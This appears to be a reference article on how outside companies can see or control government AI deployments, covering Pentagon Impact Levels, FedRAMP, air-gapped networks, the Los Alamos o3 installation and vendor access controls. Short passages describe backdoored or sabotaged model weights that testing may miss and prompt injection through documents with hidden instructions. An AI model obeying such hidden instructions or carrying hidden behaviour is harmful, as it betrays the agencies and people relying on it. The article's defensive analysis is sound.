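# Vendor access and isolation in government AI systems

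## The parties, the data and the kinds of vendor access

Vendor access in a government AI system is an outside company's ability to see what officials do with a model or to change how the model behaves. Isolation is the mix of network barriers, hardware protections, staffing rules and contract terms that limits that ability. Governments mostly buy large AI models from companies that normally choose the machines their products run on and write the rules for using them. An agency with secret material cannot accept that arrangement, so it asks for the model to run somewhere else or under someone else's control. How much this limits the company's access varies considerably between deployments.

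Most of the public evidence comes from the United States, and much of it from the Pentagon. The Pentagon's formal name is the Department of Defense, but the Trump administration calls it the Department of War.

### Four parties

The agency is the government body whose staff use the model. The model developer is the company that trained it, such as OpenAI, which trained the models behind ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which trained Claude. The cloud operator, such as Amazon Web Services (AWS) or Microsoft, runs the machines that host the model. The integrator builds the model into a system that officials can use for a particular job. Palantir is the best-known integrator in this field because of Maven, software that the US military uses for intelligence and operations. "Vendor" can mean the developer, the cloud operator or the integrator, so readers usually need to check which one is meant when a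 source describes what "the vendor" can see.

One company may hold two of these roles. Google, for example, trains the Gemini models and also runs a cloud. A single service can also depend on several companies. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) sets security rules for the Pentagon's use of commercial clouds. Its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) gives the example of company A selling software that runs on company B's cloud, which sits in company C's data centre. DISA applies its requirements to all three, but holds the company with the government contract responsible for the whole. That company must also disclose the services it has built on. An agency can therefore contract with one firm while its documents pass through another firm's machines.

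Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026). Military users worked in Palantir's software, which used Anthropic's model.

### What a deployment produces

The workload consists of the prompts, retrieved files, outputs and logs involved in using a model. The prompt is what the model receives, and it often contains instructions that the integrator's software adds and the user never sees. Retrieved files are documents that the software fetches for the model to work from. The output is the model's reply, or the action it takes if it can operate other tools. The logs record what happened.

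The amount of data in a workload depends on what the agency has connected to the AI system. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official complained that productivity suffered because GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general-purpose AI platform, could not work inside an email inbox and had no API through which other programs could call it. These limits also prevent the platform from pulling the official's email into a prompt, where a vendor might conceivably see it.

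Some logs hold the full text of every exchange, while others hold only the time, the user's account, the model version and an error code. Billing records hold even less. Developers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word, so they need a token count and an account to charge, but not the text.

The weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, are on the list because they are the developer's secret rather than the agency's. Anyone who holds them can run the model, so a developer that delivers weights to a government network has to trust the people there, much as the agency has to trust the developer. Answering a query does not change the weights, so a government document could enter them only if someone later used it for training.

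### Classification and approval

The US government sorts sensitive national security information into three main levels, which the German broadcaster DW lists as confidential, secret and top secret. The level reflects how much damage disclosure would do. A clearance lets a person handle material up to a given level, but only if they also have a need to know, meaning that their work requires the particular item. For example, an engineer at a cloud company may hold a secret clearance but have no work-related need to read an agency's secret prompts.

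A lot of government information is sensitive but not classified. Officials call much of it controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits an agency to protect.

For unclassified work in the cloud, the main gateway is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which gives agencies a common way to assess commercial services. The programme began in 2011, but Congress put it into law only at the end of 2022, and a 2024 overhaul made nearly all older descriptions of it obsolete, according to FedRAMP's *The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program*. Services now receive a class instead of the former Low, Moderate or High grade. *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, matches classes B, C and D to those grades and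 describes class A as a new transitional step for companies that plan to go higher.

Each agency, rather than FedRAMP, decides whether it may use a service. Under the rules that FedRAMP (2026) launched on 24 June, the agency issues its own Authorization to Operate and then sends FedRAMP a copy of the authorization letter. According to FedRAMP's *Federal Agencies*, the Office of Management and Budget, inspectors general and the Government Accountability Office police the result, not FedRAMP.

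The Pentagon adds its own scale, the Impact Levels, which grade a cloud service by the sensitivity of the data it may hold and the harm a breach would do. The numbering has gaps because DISA merged levels 1 and 3 into levels 2 and 4, according to *DoD Cloud Computing SRG*, an explainer by the cloud vendor Knox Systems. The definitions below follow DISA's January 2025 guide.

| Level | Data | Who may share the service | Usual connection for Pentagon users |
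|---|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public and low-sensitivity unclassified data | Any customer, including the public | The internet |
| IL4 | CUI | Government customers and companies that support them, with some exceptions | Approved gateways from the Pentagon's unclassified network |
| IL5 | CUI that needs more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Federal agencies, or the Pentagon alone | Approved gateways from the Pentagon's unclassified network |
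| IL6 | Classified data up to secret | Federal agencies, or the Pentagon alone, on dedicated infrastructure | Private connections to the Pentagon's secret network, or other approved circuits |

The table omits IL7 because DISA's guide only goes up to secret, and other Pentagon policies cover anything higher. But officials still use the label. Breaking Defense calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* describes it as covering top secret and other highly sensitive material. Because IL7 has no published definition comparable to IL6's, an outsider cannot tell exactly which controls an "IL7" service has met.

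Authorization is a government official's formal acceptance of the risk of running a system. For commercial clouds, DISA requires two steps. DISA first assesses the service and, if satisfied, grants a provisional authorization at a given Impact Level. An official for the agency that will use the service then weighs the risk to the agency's information and grants an Authorization to Operate.

The provisional authorization applies to a specific service, not to the whole company. The DoD Cyber Exchange's 2025 list has separate entries for AWS GovCloud at IL4, AWS GovCloud at IL5 and the AWS Secret Region at IL6. Software that runs on an approved cloud benefits from that cloud's compliance but still needs its own approval. DISA can revoke an authorization but treats this as an extreme measure. It also asks for six months' notice before a cloud provider changes owners.

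A government system can be authorized even if its vendors can read the data. An authorizing official may know that a cloud operator's engineers can reach the system in an emergency and approve it anyway because the safeguards around those engineers look adequate.

### The May 2026 agreements

On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its IL6 and IL7 networks for "lawful operational use". The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists them as SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI, which develops the Grok models, as *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren points out.

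The eight companies with agreements have different roles, so they are not all in the same position to see or change government work. OpenAI develops models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, called Microsoft and AWS infrastructure companies. Reflection, a start-up backed by NVIDIA, makes open-source models, whose weights a customer can hold and run for itself.

A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the eight companies were already on contract and that others were still settling the details. The announcements gave no prices and no date for the models to become available. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight had full authorization, and the Pentagon did not answer its questions. The safest reading is that the agreements made access to classified networks possible, but that at least some of the products still needed the two-step approval,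 or its equivalent above secret.

By September some of these models were in use. According to Vincent, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms, and that Maven users now had ChatGPT and Grok. Anthropic had been the first AI company on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI*.

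The unclassified side is far larger, or at least far better documented. GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and handles data up to IL5. When the Pentagon announced the eight agreements, it said that 1.3 million people had used the platform in five months and written tens of millions of prompts. That is fewer than 80 prompts per person, so many of them must have used it only lightly. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported at the start of September that the platform had since added ChatGPT and Grok. Later that month, a senior official said it had had more than 2 million users in a single week, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the Pentagon's AI office, told Federal News Network that the department wants to extend the platform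 to IL6 and IL7, which would expand vendor access to secret material beyond a few specialist programmes.

### What "access" means

Read access lets a company see the content of a workload, while control access lets it change, restrict or switch off a model or the system around it. A company can have one without the other. A developer that hands over its weights for use on a closed network may never see a prompt, but it set the model's behavior during training and decides whether to supply a successor. A contractor who reviews logs for quality may read thousands of prompts without being able to change anything.

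Both definitions depend on ability rather than permission. A contract can forbid a company's staff to open customer files while their accounts still let them do it. Such a promise has value because breaking it would have legal and commercial consequences, but it protects the agency differently from a system in which the staff have no working account. Vendors' public statements often do not specify which kind of protection they mean.

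The data a company might read is either content or metadata. Content is the prompt, the files and the answer. Metadata is information about the exchange, such as who sent it, when, from which office, how long it was and whether a filter stopped it. Metadata is often harmless, but it can reveal unusual activity. If a unit that normally sends 200 requests a day sent 9,000 on a Saturday night, nearly all of them to a translation tool, someone who saw only the usage figures would know that something had happened and could make a fair guess at what kind of thing it was.

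FedRAMP's proposed definition of "federal customer data" covers what an agency or its users upload, store or supply to a service, according to LogicGate, a maker of compliance software. The definition leaves out service metadata, analytics and telemetry (the technical readings that a service sends back to its maker). Davis Wright Tremaine, a law firm, quotes the new rules as tying reportable incidents to the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. If the final definition follows the proposal, a leak of usage records alone might not count as a reportable incident.

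Access also differs by duration. With standing access, an engineer can log in to the system at any time, with or without a reason. Case-by-case access begins with a request, for example to repair a fault, and ends when the approval expires. Agencies tend to prefer case-by-case access because each visit has a stated purpose and leaves a record. The benefit depends on how carefully the approver reviews requests, since granting every one within a minute in effect restores standing access and only adds paperwork.

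Finally, vendors in the same system can have different access to an agency's data. Even if a developer truthfully says it cannot see what an agency does with its model, the cloud operator may still run the machines that hold the prompts, and the integrator may still keep full logs to debug its software. Under DISA's rules, a product inherits the security record of the cloud it runs on, but the ability to read data is not inherited in this way. It depends on which company has the accounts, the keys or the hardware.

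A useful claim about access therefore specifies who has access, to what data and under what conditions. Here is a hypothetical example: "The cloud operator's cleared engineers can read prompt logs for four hours after the agency approves a repair request, and the developer receives a monthly count of tokens." An official could check this claim and object to a specific part of it. "The vendor has no access to government data" is less useful because it could describe almost any arrangement.

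### One query in three settings

Suppose an analyst asks a model to summarise a 40-page report. This simplified example does not describe an actual product, and real contracts and configurations differ in nearly every detail.

The report differs across the three settings because the same document could not properly go to all three. In the first, the analyst pastes a report that the government has already published into a developer's public chatbot. FedRAMP treats public chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok like search engines, outside its scope, so long as staff enter only public or non-sensitive information. In the second, the report contains CUI, and the analyst works in an integrator's application inside a government cloud region, a group of data centres that a cloud operator reserves for government customers and their contractors. In the third, the report is secret, and the system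 has an air gap, meaning it has no network connection to the outside.

For this illustration, we assume that the cloud operator hosts the model in the government region, where the developer's staff have no accounts and the operator's own staff need approval for each visit. We also assume that the agency's staff and cleared contractors run everything on the air-gapped system from inside. "Can" in the table refers to technical ability, regardless of what the contract permits.

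| Step | Commercial service, published report | Government cloud region, CUI report | Air-gapped system, secret report |
|---|---|---|---|
| The analyst sends the request | The developer can read and alter it. The cloud operator beneath may be able to read it | The agency and the integrator can read and alter it. The cloud operator can read it after approval | Agency staff and cleared contractors inside can read and alter it |
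| The report reaches the model | The analyst pastes it in, so the same companies can read it | The integrator's software fetches it from the agency's files, and the integrator can alter which files the software fetches | The same software does the fetching, but only people inside can read the files or change the settings |
| The model produces the summary | The developer can read it, and can alter the model or its filters at any time | The cloud operator may be able to read it in the machine's memory, and can alter which version runs. The developer cannot read it | People inside can read it and can replace the model. The developer can do neither |
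| Logs remain | The developer holds content and metadata | The agency holds the content. The cloud operator holds metadata | The agency holds both |
| Someone pays | The developer sees the account, the time and the volume | The cloud operator sees the volume and may pass totals to the developer | The developer sees only the totals that the agency reports |
| A new version appears | The developer installs it when it likes | The developer supplies it and the cloud operator installs it, perhaps on a date the agency picks | The developer supplies it. The agency brings it in or declines |

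In the commercial setting the developer can do nearly everything, but this hardly matters when the analyst is working with a published report. The weak point is the analyst's judgement. If the analyst pastes in an internal draft by mistake, the chatbot will summarise it as it would the report, and the developer can read it. Under FedRAMP's test, scope depends on how a product is used, so the same chatbot can be out of scope for one task and in scope for the next. In FedRAMP's own examples, a coding assistant is out of scope when it works on public code but in scope when it works on a restricted repository. A shared service that searches an agency's internal documents is also in scope.

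The government region is the hardest of the three to describe because so much depends on which company runs which part. AWS has approval to host IL2 data in its ordinary US regions, IL4 and IL5 data in GovCloud, and IL6 data in its Secret Region. Pentagon customers at IL4 and IL5 must also connect through approved access points, according to the DoD CIO's *Cloud Security Playbook Overview* (2024). These arrangements govern where the machines are and how traffic reaches them, but not which company operates the model. If the developer ran its own service inside the region, with its own staff on call, much of the first column would move into the second, because the developer could again read prompts and change filters, though under tighter rules and perhaps with fewer people. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to keep data unreadable while the machine works on it, would change the entry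 about memory.

FedRAMP's scope rules cover a shared cloud platform but generally exclude independent software that an agency installs in its own portion of that platform. A model that an agency installs and runs for itself might therefore need only the agency's own authorization, while the same model offered as a shared service would also need FedRAMP's. This is an inference, because FedRAMP gives no example that involves model weights.

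The integrator, in the middle column, can change the summary without touching the model. It can alter the hidden instructions sent with the request ("keep to one page", "leave out personal names"), or the search settings that decide whether the model receives the whole report or six extracts. The analyst sees a summary either way. If the summary leaves out a key paragraph, the developer cannot find out why from its own side, because it has neither the instructions nor the search settings.

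On the air-gapped system, the developer cannot read the report, the request or the summary, and it won't know that anyone asked for a summary unless the agency tells it. People inside the boundary can still read them. DISA requires the whole infrastructure of an IL6 service to be separate from the provider's other systems but expects it to be an exact or close copy of the commercial product, so the service needs people who know how to run that product. Some of them may work for the cloud operator or the integrator. They hold clearances and use accounts inside the boundary, so a vendor's employee on site may be able to see data that the company's headquarters cannot.

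## How government environments are separated from other networks

"Isolated" can describe three arrangements. With physical separation, the government's data sits on machines that no outside customer uses. With logical separation, several customers share the machines and software keeps them apart, often by giving each customer a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a real one. Network separation limits which outside systems can send traffic to the government's machines, and by what route.

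Sandia National Laboratories' *SandiaAI chat* describes a system that seems to rely on logical separation, which keeps other customers out without giving Sandia its own data centre. Sandia, one of the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, wanted its staff to be able to ask sensitive but unclassified questions. It set up its own copy of ChatGPT in a separate environment within Microsoft's Azure cloud instead of using the ordinary company licence.

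Physical separation can also exist without much network separation. For example, a cloud operator might put an agency's servers in a locked cage but manage them from the same console as its commercial servers. No other customer could touch the hardware, but an engineer at headquarters could still log in, and so could a hacker who stole the engineer's password.

DISA, whose cloud guide sets the rules for each Impact Level, gives several reasons for caution about shared machines. A flaw in the virtualization software could let one customer reach another's data, and the operator's privileged staff could reach it through the management systems. If the police seize a disk because of something one customer did, they also get any agency files stored on it.

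Inside a classified network, logical separation is also used to keep cleared people away from material they have no need to know. In *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026), Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs the data company Unstructured, gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq, who should not be able to ask an AI assistant for the real names of American agents in Asia. The usual remedy is to keep documents in separate libraries and let the software fetch only from those the analyst may open. Cutting the network off from the internet does not prevent this kind of access, because the analyst is already inside the network.

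An air gap is the strictest form of network separation, but people use the term loosely. The Pentagon's secret network, SIPRNet, does not connect directly to the internet, but it is large and has users across the military. Those users can easily reach a model on SIPRNet, even though the developer cannot reach it from its headquarters.

An air gap also does not stop people from carrying things across it. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at an Iranian enrichment plant that had no internet connection, most likely after someone brought it in on a USB drive. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, warns that the closed networks for US nuclear weapons work are not immune to attack either. It expresses more concern about the unclassified systems around them, such as the staging areas that hold data before it is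 transferred.

### What each Impact Level demands

At IL2, the lowest level, DISA accepts the separation a service needed for FedRAMP Moderate authorization and assesses nothing further. At IL4, customers may still share hardware, but the cloud operator must show strong logical separation through encryption or access controls and monitor for anyone who gets past it. The operator must also be able to answer a search warrant for another customer's data without handing over the Pentagon's.

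DISA's guide is inconsistent about IL5. One passage says that logical separation from other unclassified cloud infrastructure can be enough at IL2, IL4 and IL5. But the specific rules for IL5 require physical separation from all customers outside the federal government, including state and local agencies, and allow logical separation only among federal customers. A note says the IL5 rules are under review in coordination with the National Security Agency (NSA). An operator would be wise to follow the specific rules, which are stricter, but a buyer who hears that a service "meets IL5" should ask which kind of separation it has.

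An IL6 service must run on machines that serve only federal customers and stand in a building the government has approved for classified work. Different agencies' secret projects may share those machines, with software separating them. The service must also be a closed environment with its own processing, storage and management systems. An older version of the rule, which Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* reproduces, allowed this environment to connect only to SIPRNet. The January 2025 text no longer names SIPRNet at that point.

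For vendor access, the most important difference between IL5 and IL6 is probably in the management systems, the tools a cloud operator's engineers use to start, stop, repair and inspect machines. At IL4 and IL5, DISA's assessors consider how far these tools connect to the operator's corporate network, but the guide states that it gives no specifics. Two IL5 services could therefore differ considerably in how easily the operator's headquarters staff can reach them. At IL6 the management systems must be inside the closed environment, so an engineer needs access to the secret enclave before working on any machine.

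Location rules apply at every level. Pentagon data must stay under exclusive US legal jurisdiction, which normally means the 50 states, the District of Columbia and outlying US areas. An authorizing official can approve another location, and a base abroad may qualify. Operators must give the agency a list of the places where its data could be.

A system that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) classes as on-premises may be in a building owned by a private company whose staff manage it remotely. DISA counts a shipping container of a company's servers as on-premises if it stands on a base. It classes equipment in a commercial data centre as "virtually on-premises" if the equipment serves only the Pentagon, connects to the Pentagon's network and sits in its own cage, room or locked cabinets, with electronic entry controls, cameras and alarms. Engineers may manage this equipment from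 dedicated workstations or remotely through dedicated virtual desktops.

DISA also requires services at IL4 and IL5 to keep working if the Pentagon cuts itself off from the internet during a conflict or an attack. A chatbot that had to contact the developer's commercial servers to check a licence or filter a prompt would presumably fail this requirement.

### Four designs

A government region of a commercial cloud is the government environment most like what a company would buy. The cloud operator owns the machines and runs them with much the same tools it uses in its other regions. Once the government has approved a new model, the operator can deliver it over its own network.

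A secret or top-secret region is a second copy of the cloud, housed in cleared buildings and not connected to the operator's commercial network. According to German, the 2024 deal that put Claude on the Pentagon's classified networks worked this way, with Amazon Web Services supplying the cloud beneath Palantir's software. On 30 June 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for US nuclear weapons, announced a cloud built with Amazon for Secret/Restricted Data, a category that covers nuclear weapons secrets. It is the first cloud with an enterprise authorization for such data, according to NNSA (2026).

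The third design puts a company's platform inside sensitive compartmented information facilities (SCIFs), secure rooms that the government has accredited for intelligence work. On 30 July 2026 CoreWeave, which rents AI processors to the big model developers, announced a plan of this kind with the defence contractor Leidos. Constantin (2026), in *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*, describes clearance, rather than a shortage of chips, as the main constraint. Leidos, which already does classified work, will support accreditation and handle security operations, data engineering and delivery to the agencies. CoreWeave will supply the computing platform for training and running models.

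In the announcement, CoreWeave says only that it "plans to offer" the service. If the plan goes ahead as described, Leidos's staff may well see more of the agencies' data than CoreWeave's staff, because data engineering, unlike supplying processors, involves handling the data.

Finally, the government can own the computer. The best-known example with a commercial model on it is the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Government ownership means that no commercial cloud operator has access to the machine, but people outside the civil service still do, because a company, Triad National Security, manages the laboratory for the NNSA. In July 2026, NNSA unveiled plans for two more government-owned machines at Los Alamos, Mission and Vision, which Hewlett Packard Enterprise will build with NVIDIA processors (NNSA, 2026).

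| Design | Who owns the machines | Main separation | How a new model arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government region | Cloud operator | Machines reserved for government customers and contractors, approved gateways | The operator adds it over its own network |
| Secret or top-secret region | Cloud operator | Cleared buildings, no commercial connection | Staff move a copy across the boundary |
| Vendor's cloud in accredited rooms | Probably the vendor | Sealed rooms and a closed network | Probably as in a secret region, with the integrator's help |
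| Government supercomputer | Government | Its own hardware on a classified network | The developer delivers the weights |

An agency that wants the newest model quickly will tend to prefer the designs near the top of the table. Designs lower in the table let the cloud operator or developer see less and leave the agency with more work.

### How a model enters a closed network

Bringing a model onto a closed network usually takes five steps: transfer, an integrity check, testing, authorization and installation. The order varies, and testers often need temporary permission to connect the system before final approval.

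Moving a model's weights onto a closed network is fairly easy. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive or can cross a one-way link running at one gigabit per second in about four and a half hours. But the weights also need software to load them, drivers for the processors, and whatever filters the developer or the agency wants around them. Someone has to bring each of these components in from outside, whereas an engineer on a commercial service can download a missing one in seconds.

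The integrity check confirms that the files arrived unaltered. The sender runs the weights through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 64-character fingerprint. The recipient repeats the calculation and compares the results. If even a single number in the weights has changed, the fingerprints will differ.

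The recipient has to get the original fingerprint by a separate route, or with a digital signature that proves who issued it. Otherwise, someone who swapped the file could swap the fingerprint too. A match proves only that the copy is the same as the file the developer fingerprinted, so the check will pass even if an intruder altered the weights before the developer fingerprinted them.

Staff first test whether the model works at all. They can ask it a fixed set of questions and compare its answers with the developer's, which would catch a corrupted setting or a missing component. They then have to find out whether it is good enough for the job, which takes longer. Some faults, including behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden in the model, may appear only in circumstances the testers never try.

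A company cannot obtain DISA's provisional authorization at IL6 until its building has a facility clearance, and it cannot get that clearance without a contract for classified work. According to DISA's guide, the company therefore cannot obtain the authorization before it wins the contract unless it already has an IL6 service or a building cleared under another contract. This gives firms with cleared buildings a considerable advantage, and helps explain why model developers have worked through Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir, and why CoreWeave wants to work with Leidos.

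Approval for one deployment of a product also does not cover another. If a company has approval for its commercial cloud and then builds a copy on a military base, assessors can draw on the earlier assessment, but they have to re-examine the parts that depend on the new hardware and location.

Installation comes last and may be the quickest step. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that replacing one model with another is simple, and the magazine's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* puts the time for a swap at minutes.

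### What cross-domain devices can and cannot judge

Data can cross the boundary on a drive carried by a courier or through a cross-domain device, which sits between two networks of different classification and passes only approved data. The simplest is a data diode, which allows traffic in one direction. Some diodes have a light source on one side and a sensor on the other, so nothing can physically flow back. More elaborate devices, often called guards, inspect the data passing through them.

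A guard can check that a file matches its declared type, follows that type's structural rules and contains no known malware. It can also remove hidden metadata or rebuild a document using only its permitted elements. It can search traffic leaving a secret network for classification labels and forbidden words, and hold anything suspicious for a person to review.

All of these are checks on form. For model weights, a guard can confirm that the file has the expected size and layout and holds only numbers. The last check is useful because some older model formats can also carry code that runs when somebody opens the file. But a filter cannot distinguish the numbers in a sound model from those in a sabotaged one, and nobody can read several hundred billion of them and predict how the model will answer a question.

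Outgoing text is similarly difficult to check. Suppose an analyst asks a model on a secret network to summarise three secret reports, and the summary mentions that a ship will be in port on Tuesday. If the summary has no label and contains none of the forbidden words, a guard may let it through. Whether the sentence about the ship is secret depends on where the fact came from and what an adversary could do with it. Language models make this worse because they paraphrase fluently and can produce far more text than reviewers can read.

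### Los Alamos and Venado

Venado opened in April 2024 as a machine for unclassified science. It has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper chips, which combine an ordinary processor with one designed for AI. Los Alamos National Laboratory intended from the start to move it into a classified environment, according to the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025).

In January 2025, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that a commercial OpenAI model would run on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer. The laboratory said that Venado would move to a secure, classified network shared by Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* said that the company would work with Microsoft to deploy o1, or another of its reasoning models, for researchers at the three laboratories.

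In May 2025, an OpenAI representative with armed security delivered the weights of the o3 model in locked metal briefcases, according to a passage quoted in *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*. Researchers first used the model for a wide range of science. *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (Keating, 2026), published by Vox, reports that the supercomputer moved to a secure network in August so that researchers could use it for weapons research.

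Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced on 28 August 2025 that Venado had moved to a classified network "earlier this year" and was now running o3, for work that would include the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats. The laboratory's director, Thom Mason, said this was the first use of OpenAI's reasoning models for national security on a government computer of this kind. In the announcement, the laboratory did not mention briefcases or say who installed the weights, what checks they went through or whether OpenAI's staff have accounts on the machine.

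The two accounts agree on the model and the machine but leave the date of the move slightly unclear. The laboratory's article from 8 May 2025 describes the move as already under way, while Keating puts it in August. It may have taken all summer. On Keating's dates, the weights reached Los Alamos before the machine joined the classified network, so a courier would not have had to carry them across an air gap.

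If Venado was still on an open network in May, the briefcases were not needed to cross an air gap, and the main purpose of the briefcases and guards was probably to keep OpenAI's model weights secret. Anyone who copied the weights could have run o3 without paying for it or studied it for weaknesses. After the move, Venado held the government's secrets as well as OpenAI's.

Taking the machine to the classified network with o3 already on it also avoided a transfer across the boundary, but any successor to o3 would need one. o3 was already ageing when the laboratory announced that it was running OpenAI's "latest" reasoning model, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier, on 7 August 2025. The model's age may not have troubled users much. Grider, whom Keating interviewed, said demand was overwhelming from the start. He was surprised by how fast people came to depend on the tool.

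### The cost in time

Los Alamos had OpenAI's o3 running on a classified network within four and a half months of the model's public release on 16 April 2025, which is quick for classified computing. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) says Microsoft took 18 months to make GPT-4 available in its air-gapped cloud for top secret work. The comparison is rough because the 18 months may run from the start of Microsoft's project rather than from GPT-4's public release. Much of that time presumably went into building the first service of its kind, which later models could reuse.

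The Pentagon now wants to deploy new AI models much faster. In a strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) says that it cannot work with models that are "months or years old". It orders its Chief Digital and AI Office to set up a delivery schedule with AI vendors so that the latest models can be deployed "within 30 days of public release", and makes this a primary criterion for future model purchases.

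The memorandum calls for a schedule that "enables" deployment in 30 days, which is weaker than a deadline for every network. It also calls for rapid updates "across all echelons", meaning levels of command, but does not specify whether the 30-day limit applies equally to unclassified, secret and top secret systems. A model made only for government customers, such as Anthropic's Claude Gov, may have no public release from which to count the 30 days.

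Even so, 30 days would be a big change for a classified network. Moving the files takes hours and installing them takes minutes, so testing and approval would take up nearly all of the month. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that software changes there can be "excruciating", and that even installing Microsoft Office takes many months. DISA's guide says that an NSA evaluation of a cloud operator's system for managing encryption keys will take at least three months. A new model on an approved cloud would not normally need that evaluation again, but a new cloud might.

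The replacement of Claude during 2026 gives some idea of how quickly models enter classified networks in practice. The Pentagon allowed six months to remove Claude from these networks, and most of the work had moved to its replacements by September. That is far longer than 30 days, but it is an imperfect measure of how fast a model can enter, because staff also had to rebuild the tools around Claude and learn how its replacements behaved. Scientific American expected this additional work to be the hardest part.

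The memorandum lists Authorizations to Operate, testing and certification among the "blockers" that officials must eliminate. It calls for offices to accept one another's authorizations quickly, and creates a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements, except those set by law. *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a naval officer, discusses the 30-day rule alongside the binding provisions of that year's defence authorization act, which the board cannot waive.

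There is a reasonable case for the rule. A government that spends a year approving each model will give its analysts tools the public has already stopped using, while a less scrupulous adversary may not wait. Delay also holds up security fixes. If a researcher publishes a trick that makes a model obey instructions hidden in a document, the developer might fix its commercial service the same week, but the copy on a closed network stays vulnerable until someone imports the new version. By then, anyone can read how the trick works. An attacker would struggle to reach the isolated copy directly, but a document with hidden instructions could still get there, because intelligence agencies collect documents from their adversaries and bring them inside.

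Delay can also be useful, because commercial customers discover many of a new model's faults in its first weeks, and an agency that waits can learn from their experience. The memorandum states that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning the use of models that do not fully behave as intended. That may be right for drafting emails, but it is harder to accept for planning military operations, where a fault could kill people and outsiders would be unlikely to hear of it.

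The 30-day target looks achievable in government regions of commercial clouds, where the operator already has a connection and a routine for updates. The public evidence so far suggests it is not achievable on secret and top secret networks. The memorandum called for GenAI.mil to give staff leading models "at all classification levels", but German reported that three months later the platform still handled only unclassified work. Officials would not give him a date for extending it to classified work.

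Faster updates would also mean more traffic across the boundary. An agency that brought in a new model every month would open its network to a developer's files at least twelve times a year, and its testers would have a few weeks each time to find problems in them.

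## How a provider's staff are kept from reading data on its own machines

Network separation keeps outsiders away from a government system, but people still have to run its machines. In a government cloud region, those people mostly work for the cloud operator, and an agency will want assurance that they cannot read its documents. Cloud operators routinely encrypt data in storage and in transit, so someone who steals a disk or taps a cable gets only data they cannot read.

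A model cannot process encrypted text, though, so the machine has to decrypt a prompt first, and the readable version then sits in memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, write that during this time an ordinary server exposes the prompt, the answer, the intermediate data the model keeps about the conversation and the weights. Anyone with enough control of the host machine could read them, such as an engineer who controls the hypervisor (the software that divides one computer into several virtual ones) or someone with physical access to the hardware.

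Cloud operators sell several controls that limit their staff's access to customer data. The weaker ones require staff to ask permission before viewing the data, while the stronger ones are designed to remove their ability to view it.

### Customer approval of support access

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox lets a customer refuse a Microsoft engineer's request to see the customer's data. According to Microsoft, an engineer who cannot fix a fault with the usual tools requests temporary extra permissions. If the repair needs direct access to customer data, the request goes to an approver at the customer, who has four days to respond before it expires. An approval lasts only for the period given in the request, and Microsoft logs the decision. The service covers many products, including OpenAI's models on Azure.

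Lockbox does not apply in an emergency, such as a major outage or a security incident. It also does not apply when an engineer sees customer data by accident while repairing the platform, or when an outside authority makes a legal demand for the data. Microsoft describes these emergencies as rare and says most don't require anyone to see customer data. The emergency and legal exceptions still existed in April 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026).

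The agency therefore has to trust Microsoft to decide correctly which requests need approval. Microsoft also keeps the technical ability to reach the data, so Lockbox only replaces standing access with case-by-case access. Google sells a similar approval tool, and Google Cloud's *Access Approval documentation* describes a companion product that records what Google's staff do when they access customer data.

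### Customer-held keys

A customer that holds its own encryption key can cut the cloud operator off from stored data. AWS's *External key stores* describes an arrangement in which AWS encrypts data with its own key material and the customer's equipment, outside AWS, then encrypts the result again, so neither party can decrypt it alone. If the customer disconnects its equipment, AWS can no longer decrypt the stored data, except in services that briefly keep a working key in memory.

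AWS does not recommend that most customers keep their encryption keys on their own equipment. The equipment adds another point of failure, and a customer who loses the key permanently loses the data. AWS thinks the added risk of outages and delays will usually outweigh the security benefit.

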